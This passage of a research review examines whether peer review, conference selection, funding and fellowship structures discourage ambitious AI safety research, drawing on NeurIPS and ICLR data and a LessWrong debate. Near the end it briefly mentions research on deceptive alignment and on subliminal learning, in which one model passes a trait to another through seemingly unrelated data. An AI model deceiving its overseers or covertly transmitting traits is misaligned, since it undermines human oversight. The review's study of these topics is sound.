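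Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, come closer to testing caution itself. In an experiment, they gave reviewers invented comments on a proposal and varied the strengths and risks they described. The risks affected the reviewers' scores more than the strengths did. However, people may read invented comments less carefully than a real proposal.

Averaging reviewers' scores can add to the problem. A solid proposal scored 8, 8 and 8 beats a divisive one scored 10, 10 and 3 by 8 to 7.7, although two of the three reviewers thought the divisive one was outstanding. *Choose Your Moments* notes that agencies typically rely on the average, while new ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. The biomedical scientists in its study did not rely on the average alone when asked to choose between projects.

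*The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compared five project grants with three prizes. The grant proposals contained risky parts, but applicants had kept them separate from the core so that their failure would not make the whole project fail. In interviews, the scientists attributed this to the highly selective review. Eight cases are too few to show how common the practice is. If it is widespread, reviewers' caution shapes proposals before anyone submits them, and a study of review scores will miss that effect.

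### Competition for money and for priority

Competition for grants could encourage originality, because applicants have to stand out, or discourage it, because they can't risk failing. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh, 2018) found signs of both in a survey of Japanese scientists. It compared research supported by competitive grants with research supported by block funding, which universities give their staff without a contest. Competitively funded work was more novel on average, but this held only for higher-status researchers, such as senior scientists and men. Among junior scientists and women, it was less novel than block-funded work.

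The survey shows only a correlation, because scientists choose which ideas to put in a grant application and which to pursue with other money. AI safety has no exact equivalent of block funding. A company salary comes closest, since researchers also receive it without competing for each project, but a company can direct its employees' research more closely than a university usually does.

Money can also change what scientists work on. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) examined how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move them even slightly from their usual work. Because the topics and sums on offer varied, the study is better evidence of cause than a survey, provided that the NIH did not offer more money for topics that scientists were about to take up anyway. The study measures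 changes of topic, which do not necessarily involve more risk.

Switching topics is probably easier in AI safety than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment, animals and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often keep the same computers and much of the same code. The rapid growth in safety papers at the main conferences is consistent with this.

Competition to publish first may harm quality instead of novelty. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who work out the shapes of proteins, using a public database that records standard measures of each structure's quality. The structures that looked most important in advance attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and less well. Hill and Stein did not assign competition at random, but the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which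 suggests that racing was at least partly the cause.

A similar study of AI safety would be difficult because there is no agreed measure of a safety paper's quality. But the pressure to hurry may well be greater in AI safety. If the frontier of AI moves as fast as Hobbhahn says, a careful paper can be out of date by the time it is published. Racing to publish would then do the most harm to the checking that safety claims depend on.

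### Cheaper experiments

The worked example assumes that a researcher can try only one project before losing a job. This is often nearly true in biomedicine, where a laboratory may need years to find out whether an idea works. But many safety experiments on language models take weeks, and AI agents can now do much of the work. A researcher who can try fifteen risky ideas in a year has about the same chance of at least one success as someone with a single safe project. Theoretical work on alignment may still take years, so the biomedical findings probably apply better to that part of the field.

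Faster research will not necessarily be bolder. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that automation also lets researchers adapt more quickly to whatever earns rewards. If reviewers prefer small, certain improvements, a researcher with a team of AI agents could use the extra capacity to produce many papers of that kind.

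## Peer review and competition at machine learning conferences

Automation will lead to many more small published papers only if somebody accepts them. For technical safety work, that decision often rests with volunteer reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Nearly all the research on these reviewers covers machine learning as a whole, so it describes the conditions safety researchers work under but doesn't show how reviewers treat safety papers.

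### What the conferences ask for

The three conferences accept roughly a quarter of what they receive.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

The NeurIPS figures come from the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the ICML figures from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* takes the ICLR figures from that conference's own retrospective. ICLR's acceptance rate rises to 38.9 per cent if withdrawals and early rejections are excluded, leaving the 13,763 papers that received a decision. NeurIPS 2026 drew 30,709 submissions, more than three times as many as in 2021, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and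 Bei, 2026).

The conferences' written criteria define originality broadly. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines state that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". Insights gained by evaluating existing methods also count, as do new combinations of known techniques if the authors explain the reasoning behind them. ICLR's reviewer guide has for several years asked for new and useful knowledge but has not required record scores. ICML's 2025 instructions also accepted creative combinations of existing ideas.

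NeurIPS sets a higher bar for two kinds of paper. "Concept & Feasibility" papers present highly novel ideas too large to validate in one paper, and "Negative Results" papers must contradict a popular belief. The requirement to contradict a popular belief could exclude useful safety work, such as a finding that a safeguard withstood 3,000 attacks, as everyone expected. A team could submit that finding as a general paper, but none of the categories is meant for replications or routine verification.

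Reviewers don't always follow the guidelines. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, has let authors report reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work.

### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. They followed up the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021 with about five times as many papers and did not tell the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment.

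| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted it | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate drops to 16.0 per cent if one ignores cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

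Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 for the part that reviewers shared, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the variation was personal opinion after correcting for leniency. This may overestimate how much reviewers agreed. If half of each corrected score were shared, the averages of two sets of three reviews would have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The two committees' averages had a correlation of only 0.55, which implies that the shared part of a single review is nearer 29 per cent.

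Discussion within each committee may explain the gap, since reviewers can persuade one another without moving closer to a second committee's view. In 2021 the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards.

Reviewers' scores were also weak predictors of later influence. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the correlation between an accepted paper's score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted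 ones.

The 2014 reviewers also judged whether each paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". This judgement predicted an accepted paper's citations slightly better than the main score did, with a correlation of 0.16. The two committees agreed on it less than on the main score, with a correlation of 0.27. Comparisons with the main score are rough because a yes-or-no scale lowers correlations, but the results suggest that reviewers have some ability to recognise unusual work and often disagree about which work is unusual.

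Between 2014 and 2021, submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold with no obvious rise in disagreement. More recent data from ICLR look worse. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report that the number of reviewed papers there rose from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 in the round for the 2027 conference. They estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, the chance that a paper in the top tenth would be rejected rose from 13 to 25 per cent. Most of the deterioration in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

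Between 2023 and 2025, the scores of different papers drew closer together as the share of ratings meaning "clear accept" fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent. This could have happened because the new submissions were mostly competent but incremental, or because reviewers became reluctant to give high marks. It isn't possible to tell which from the ratings. Reviewers of the same paper did not disagree more over this period, and the final ratings, which reviewers give after discussion, show no trend in noise from 2018 to 2025.

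### Why luck rewards many small papers

Because committees make random errors in ranking papers, a researcher can gain by submitting work just below the standard. In the NeurIPS simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper ranked between the top 3 and top 10 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of acceptance. Their other figures imply a chance of about 26 per cent for a paper in the second quarter of the ranking, even though a perfect committee would reject every paper in that quarter.

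Suppose a researcher can write either one strong paper or three modest ones in the same time:

one strong paper: 0.74 expected acceptances

three modest papers: 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 expected acceptances

With perfect selection the figures would be 1 and 0. The strong paper is still safer for someone who needs a single acceptance, because the chance that at least one of the modest papers gets in is only 59 per cent. But an employer who counts papers would slightly favour submitting the modest papers.

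Resubmission widens the gap. If the researcher sends every rejected paper to a second, equally selective conference, the strong paper's expected acceptances rise to 0.93 and those of the three modest papers to 1.36, assuming the two decisions are independent for papers of the same quality. In the 2021 experiment, the other committee accepted 14.9 per cent of rejected papers, so resubmitting a paper unchanged would succeed about one time in seven.

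The top honours don't reliably reward outstanding papers. Committees choose a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or special notice ("spotlights"), which could in principle be a large enough reward to make a risky project worthwhile. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. A researcher who spends two years on an outstanding paper can therefore be fairly confident that it will be accepted, but not that it will be honoured.

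Inconsistent reviewing has one advantage for original work. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones. An unusual idea rejected by one conference then has a chance at the next, whereas a prejudice shared by all reviewers would keep it out of every conference.

These calculations show an incentive, but not how many people act on it. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2 per cent of its authors submitted more than 20 papers in one cycle, so the caps that conferences have begun to introduce affect few people. A researcher who turns one good project into three papers would not show up in that figure.

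### Do reviewers punish novelty?

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and they suggest that reviewers like work they consider new. In the clear-cut cases that Liu and Zhai examined, ratings of novelty closely matched the conference's decisions. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a paper's overall rating correlated most strongly with its contribution score, ahead of its soundness score.

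Reviewers' comments show what they mean by novelty. In examples from ICLR 2026 collected by *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one reviewer praised a paper for defining a completely new problem, and another said a paper was unlike most they had seen at ICLR in recent years. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 ICLR submissions and found that reviewers often checked the authors' claims against earlier work. Some reviewers judged the paper as a whole, while others judged each contribution separately. Typical reviews are probably less careful, because the sample was limited to submissions whose reviews discussed novelty in unusual detail.

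None of this proves that reviewers reward new ideas. They may call a paper novel because they like it, or fail to see what is new in a paper from an unfamiliar tradition. Acceptance also depends on more than novelty. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that clear writing and prompt, substantial replies to reviewers were associated with higher acceptance rates. The replies themselves may not have raised those rates, since stronger papers may be easier to defend.

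Reviewers also disagree about what is new. *Are We Truly Innovating?* (Mostafa, Nguyen and Ahmadi, 2026) used a language model to extract remarks about novelty from 102,021 reviews of 37,899 papers at ICLR and NeurIPS. Reviewers agreed on 49.4 per cent of the papers, split into a majority and a minority on 32.9 per cent, and split evenly on 17.7 per cent. The first figure overstates agreement, because 6,778 of the papers had only one review in the data. If those all counted as agreement, reviewers agreed on only 38 per cent of the remaining papers.

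Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether reviewers penalise novelty in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), using a measure that didn't rely on reviewers' judgements. They scored about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, mostly in biology and physics, by how unusual their combinations of cited journals were, much as Uzzi and colleagues had done. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Conventional work had a bigger advantage, of 16.3 points, but the novelty and conventionality scores describe different parts of a reference list, so a paper can be high on both. Among manuscripts with similar reviewer recommendations, editors still favoured novel ones.

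This contradicts the common belief that peer review is hostile to new ideas, at least for finished work. It also fits Gross and Bergstrom's theory that reviewers of results reward surprises more than reviewers of proposals do. However, some authors may never send their strangest work to a selective journal. Wang and colleagues' finding that highly novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors is consistent with that.

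The journal study doesn't settle the question for machine learning, where reviewers are often students, deadlines are short and citation patterns between venues reveal less about novelty. A direct test would score every ICLR submission for novelty against earlier papers, using one of the better text-based measures, and compare the scores of accepted and rejected papers that had similar soundness ratings. There is no good evidence yet that conference reviewers punish novelty, but there is much better evidence that they judge it inconsistently.

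Repackaged ideas could become harder to catch if reviewers rely on automated tools. In a small test, Mostafa and colleagues reworded ten published papers, keeping their ideas and experiments, and submitted them to Stanford's Agentic Reviewer. The tool described all ten as novel or original.

### Values, topics and the canon

Even if reviewers judge each paper fairly, the field as a whole could still be narrow. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers published before 2020 and identified 59 values that researchers used to justify their work. The most common included performance, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

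The last figure is probably out of date, because in 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asks authors about ethics and the impact of their work on society. But reviewers don't apply these concerns consistently. In that year's experiment, among the papers that both committees reviewed, one committee flagged 23 for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. Highly cited papers may also differ from ordinary ones, and a paper on general methods can help with safety without mentioning it.

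In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that diversity had stopped growing in recent years. Work involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic work, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers with an industry co-author at leading AI conferences had risen from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

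New topics can still appear when methods vary little. Safety has grown rapidly at the three conferences, although most safety papers fall under four topics. It is hard to say whether this focus is unusually narrow without the same calculation for other areas of machine learning.

Johan Chu and James Evans suggest how growth could make a field more rigid. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), they examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, and new papers were less likely to become well known. They suggest that readers who can't keep up rely on the well-known papers, and that authors then present their ideas as extensions of those papers so that reviewers can quickly see where they fit.

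By Chu and Evans's reasoning, it should be hard for a new idea to attract attention at a conference where the number of reviewed papers increased eightfold in four years. But their result may not apply directly. Part of their evidence uses the disputed disruption index, and some studies have found rising disruption in AI, perhaps because new kinds of model have repeatedly made older work less relevant. Nobody appears to have tested whether the safety literature has settled on a canon of its own.

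### Older complaints about machine learning papers

Many of these worries predate the current surge in submissions. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) about four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing terms that suggest more than a result supports. They thought the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and poor incentives might be to blame.

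Lipton and Steinhardt's second complaint is the most relevant to novelty. An author may add three ideas to a system and report a better score, even though one idea, or better tuning, produced the whole gain. A more careful author who tests each idea separately may find that two are useless, which makes the paper look less original. Lipton and Steinhardt urged reviewers to ask themselves whether they would have preferred the paper if its authors had done a worse job.

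This problem persists. Few of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed tested their comparisons statistically, which leaves many readers unable to tell whether there was an improvement to explain. There is also still a shortage of reviewers. By ICLR's count, about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review in return.

NeurIPS has addressed some of the other complaints in its instructions. It tells reviewers that a theoretical paper needs no experiments and should explain the intuition behind its mathematics. Its *Call For Papers 2026* also invites close study of the limits of existing methods. It would take a fresh reading of the papers to establish whether authors now use less decorative mathematics or fewer suggestive names.

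### How safety papers fare

The LessWrong count covered only accepted papers, so it can't show whether safety work has a harder time than other submissions.

Researchers could use ICLR's public reviews to test whether safety papers are accepted at a different rate from other papers. If 8 per cent of the 13,763 papers decided in 2026 were about safety, there would be about 1,100 of them, enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points. Researchers could also check whether reviewers criticised safety papers more often for lack of novelty, and whether safety papers that verified an earlier result received lower ratings than those that proposed a new method. The comparison would still miss work that safety researchers never submit because they expect reviewers to dislike it.

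## Funding, jobs and training in AI safety

Conference reviewers see a safety paper only after somebody has paid for the research. Grant databases and funders' announcements show how much money is available and what it is meant for, but the evidence on how it affects researchers' choices is mostly testimony, often from people who give or receive the money.

### Who pays

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Philanthropists now give far more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main ones gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. Many of the figures are estimates.

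| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

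Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and would supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Economists sometimes express concentration as an effective number of suppliers:

effective number = 1 / Σs²

where s is each supplier's share. Ten equal funders would give 10. The listed funders give 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the money is becoming less concentrated. But counting organisations understates how much depends on a few donors. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and helped to fund Lightcone Commons. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and SFF's other donor, Jaan Tallinn, both have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash in AI company valuations could hit several funders at once.

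These totals include policy work, training and journalism. For instance, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page lists $26 million in grants to that organisation, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, so the amount for research alone was smaller.

The Tarbell page is part of Trace, Manifund's database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders. It is useful for looking up who funds an organisation but less reliable for showing which kinds of research get money, because AI assigned most of the subject labels and Manifund guessed the totals of funders that don't report their grants. Official records have gaps too. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out its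 largest AI safety grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

The largest gap in the funding figures is spending on AI companies' own safety teams. For Google DeepMind, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives only the whole company's explicit spending in 2024, £1.3 billion, without the share that went to safety. Companies also support some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies, and it has a little over $10 million.

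Governments fund research through grants as well as through their own institutes. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so companies provide part of the money, but nobody has published how much each backer gave.

### Topics chosen in advance

Many funders decide what they want before researchers apply. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million for technical safety research, including projects typically lasting 6 to 24 months. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. Stars mark the funder's favourite areas, and daggers mark those where proposals had to meet a high standard.

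A list like this makes it harder to get money for a problem the funder hasn't thought of. It can also draw people to a new problem that few would have picked on their own. The call was fairly flexible, since it could fund new organisations and invited people to get in touch even if they were unsure whether their project fitted.

Company-backed money tends to come with narrower terms. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content, and chose 11 from more than 100. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the remaining money is for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) deliberately leaves its list of topics open and says that negative results can be useful. But the funding comes as credits for the company's own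 training service, up to $50,000 per grant. Researchers can use the credits to retrain models, but not to cover living expenses while they work on theory.

A researcher whose idea is not on any funder's list of topics can send a general application to only six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin. Those six account for about 8 per cent of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety funding.

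Large funders can still go looking for unusual work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, quotes a Coefficient Giving colleague, Jake Mendel, who spends most of the working week trying to attract better proposals and sometimes steers applicants towards more ambitious ones. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving asks for "ambitious AI safety initiatives" and offers between $200,000 and more than $200 million, but the money is for people who want to found organisations, which many researchers don't want to do.

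### Are the incentives biased against ambition?

In May 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun started an argument on LessWrong about these incentives. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) called job and funding incentives "biased against research ambition" and wished that the typical safety researcher chose more ambitious problems. Braun also thanked people who had taken the risk of working on such problems and had no results yet.

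Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies that push people towards whatever problems matter at the moment. Shlegeris mostly disagreed about funding, and also doubted that the field needs more ambition, calling LessWrong readers "too enthusiastic and credulous" about novel ambitious directions. Shlegeris thought mechanistic interpretability was probably bad for the field, because it occupied people who could have done other work and its air of ambition made the research worse. Shlegeris welcomed the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but couldn't name an ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement.

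In reply, Braun narrowed the claim, saying that ambitious researchers can get funding, but that some could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. Braun also thought that ambitious proposals are hard for funders to assess because they rarely have good short-term milestones, and expected the same in most fields.

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then cited about $40 million in grants from the previous year that came quickly to mind. They funded technical work that used mathematics to seek stronger safety guarantees, by people who wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature well. Nadeau said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on ambitious work, and that the figure limits how strong a bias against such work could be but does not settle whether one exists.

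The $40 million is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. That share would be low if a third of the good proposals were of this kind, but not if a tenth were. The criterion is also a rough guide to ambition, because a mathematical project can be a small extension of a known theorem, and a very ambitious experiment may contain little mathematics. Another commenter, Adam Shai, pointed out that people use "ambitious" to describe quite different work.

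Both defenders of the funders have a conflict of interest. Nadeau works for Coefficient Giving, and Redwood has a grant from it of more than $70 million over two years. But some later grants support their case. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had announced $10 million for an institute that the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Resolution, which received the $160 million grant, has merged with Timaeus, a group that uses an abstract branch of mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

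Other commenters questioned whether more ambition would help. Richard Ngo thought trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people avoid interesting directions they can't yet see how to scale up. Jacob Pfau noted that the median safety researcher is probably new to AI safety and may be new to research, and in that case should not be much more ambitious. Pfau also highly valued narrow projects because they give quick feedback. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for newcomers, but wanted people to notice when they are choosing one and why.

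### Who can judge an unusual proposal?

A commenter called yams suggested that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals, and that most of them have strong opinions and projects of their own. But yams had never been present for a funding decision on this kind of work. Strong opinions may matter because, in Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers who expect to be proved right see little point in a study that might prove them wrong. Braun said that leading interpretability researchers are asked about far fewer proposals than they could handle, which suggests that at least one area has unused expertise.

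Grantmakers are in short supply. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they handled all the money in the bulletin, the average per person would be about $9 million to $19 million for 2025 and $31 million to $62 million for 2026. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly.

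A shortage of time could work against ambitious projects even if every grantmaker likes them. Suppose that a standard proposal takes ten hours to assess and an unusual one takes forty. The unusual proposal then has to look four times as valuable to justify the time. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that the job involves looking for whatever would justify the fastest "no", to spend time on the strongest proposals. That is a sensible way to handle a queue, but it puts proposals whose merits take a week to understand at a disadvantage.

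Good proposals may also be scarce. Before the recent growth in funding, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, Favaloro was surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" ones there were. An early, exploratory project may be excellent without being shovel-ready, so the remark is consistent with either a shortage of ideas or a preference for well-defined work.

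Smaller funders can support people who don't yet have much of a track record. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 144 averaged about $42,000. Some of Manifund's money goes through "regrantors", individuals with their own budgets, and 13 of them gave away $2 million that year. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023, long before it merged with Resolution. This example shows that a small speculative grant can lead to a large organisation, but Manifund chose it in hindsight and used it for fundraising, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

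### Short training programmes

Many people enter the field through a fellowship that pairs them with an experienced mentor for a few months. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* says that most of its fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. MATS, one of the largest programmes, had a ten-week research phase in summer 2024.

With nine weeks to produce a paper, a fellow has a strong reason to choose something that will probably work by then. Suppose that the chance of a first result is the same every week, and that the average wait is m weeks. The chance of having a result by week t is

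1 − e^(−t/m)

A modest project that takes six weeks on average to produce a result has a 78 per cent chance of producing one within nine weeks. A harder project that takes a year on average has a 16 per cent chance. Extending the nine weeks by six months raises these chances to nearly 100 per cent and 49 per cent. The modest project is then about twice as likely as the harder one to produce a result, down from about five times as likely.

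About 70 per cent of Pivotal's recent fellows continued on paid extensions of up to six months, so most had more than the initial nine weeks. But a fellow who isn't sure of getting an extension still has to choose a project at the start, and may want something finished to support the application. A mentor can reduce the risk of an unfinished project by giving the fellow one part of a longer programme. For example, participants in MATS's summer 2024 round contributed to a paper on debate that won a best paper award at ICML.

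Short projects can also produce surprising results. Fellows at Anthropic studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. A model trained to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models had the same base model. Like emergent misalignment, this was a new result from a simple experiment.

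Project lists are the best record of what programmes offer newcomers. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) classifies projects and mentors' research streams at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme, including mechanistic interpretability. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next generation of researchers should learn. Counting projects by theme needs care, because a stream may contain several projects and a project may have several themes. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for its spring round. One would use a known technique for reading a model's internal states to detect a kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic had recently described. This project recombines existing work, but SPAR's labels for it (alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability) do not show that.

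Programmes can also change what they encourage. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists theory as one of the programme's seven tracks, so fellows aren't confined to quick experiments. PIBBSS, which recruits experienced researchers from other disciplines, reported that its 2024 fellows produced more publication-ready work than its 2023 fellows and worked more on current machine learning systems. The 2024 fellows were also more senior on average, so these differences may not be due to a change in the programme's priorities.

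### Where fellows go next

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles to follow 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including some in policy and journalism. It found that 11.1 per cent went on to another fellowship, with shares of 6.9 per cent for MATS and 20.2 per cent for ERA. Most people in the sample did only one fellowship, but those who take several short posts in a row have to show results at each one.

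About 80 per cent still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. The estimate relied on AI tools and quick judgements, and the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may be less likely to mention a safety fellowship on their profiles. If the sample contained half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40 per cent (if everyone missing had left) to 90 per cent (if everyone missing had stayed).

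Most of the jobs former fellows take are at non-profits, which is a small reason not to blame AI companies for most fellows' choices. But the non-profits may reward the same things, since many depend on grants and compete with companies for staff. The data don't record what fellows worked on before or after, so they can't show whether a short programme changes the kind of research people do.

### Easy problems and central ones

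The complaint that researchers avoid the hard problems predates the present funding boom. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed several research plans and argued that most avoid what he considers the main difficulty, the danger that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. If he is right, progress on other problems may be real but help little.

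Wentworth's streetlight essay, two years later, explains how a field could end up in this position without anyone intending it. Newcomers who attack the central problems usually get nowhere and leave. Those who choose easier problems have results to show, so they stay, get funding and train the next newcomers. Companies that want to build advanced AI add to the effect, because they will prefer safety researchers whose theories imply that it can be done safely. Wentworth also argues that people flinch from problems they have repeatedly failed to solve and persuade themselves that easier ones will do, which money alone would not change.

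The argument assumes that the critics know which problems are central. Paul Christiano disputed part of this in a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made a similar case. Christiano agreed that the first attempt to align a critically dangerous system has to succeed, but thought that researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. If so, some of the work on more tractable problems may help researchers find the central ones. Deceptive alignment, for example, began as a theory, and researchers later studied related behaviour in trained models.

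Scientists normally start with the tractable part of a problem, and doing so often shows them what the hard part is. Wentworth's strongest point is that this work has to lead to something further. Researchers who have spent five years on tractable problems should be able to name a central question they can now answer better. The long series of image defences that failed in the same way is a good example of work that did not meet this test, while the shift in language model research towards control and deception is harder to dismiss.

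### What would show that incentives are the cause?

A shortage of good ambitious ideas would look much like a bias in incentives, so more testimony is unlikely to settle the argument.

Funders could check whether they are biased against ambitious proposals by asking specialists to rate a sample of past applications, both funded and rejected, for ambition and quality without knowing which had won grants. If ambitious proposals succeeded less often than others of equal quality, that would be good evidence of bias. The comparison would not cover people who never applied because they expected to be turned down, and specialists might find quality hard to judge for the same reasons grantmakers do.

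Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals marked some topics with a star and others with a dagger. If money changes what people study, the number of papers on starred topics should have grown faster after the call than the number on dagger topics, allowing for how fast each was growing before. But Open Philanthropy may have starred topics that were about to take off anyway, and faster growth would not show that the research had become more ambitious.

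An experiment with fellowships would be more convincing. A programme could promise a six-month extension to half of its fellows, chosen at random, before they picked their projects. Judges who didn't know who had received the promise would then rate the project plans. If 20 per cent of fellows would normally choose an ambitious project and the promise raised this to 35 per cent, the programme would need about 135 fellows in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and runs several rounds a year, so it could finish the trial in three rounds.

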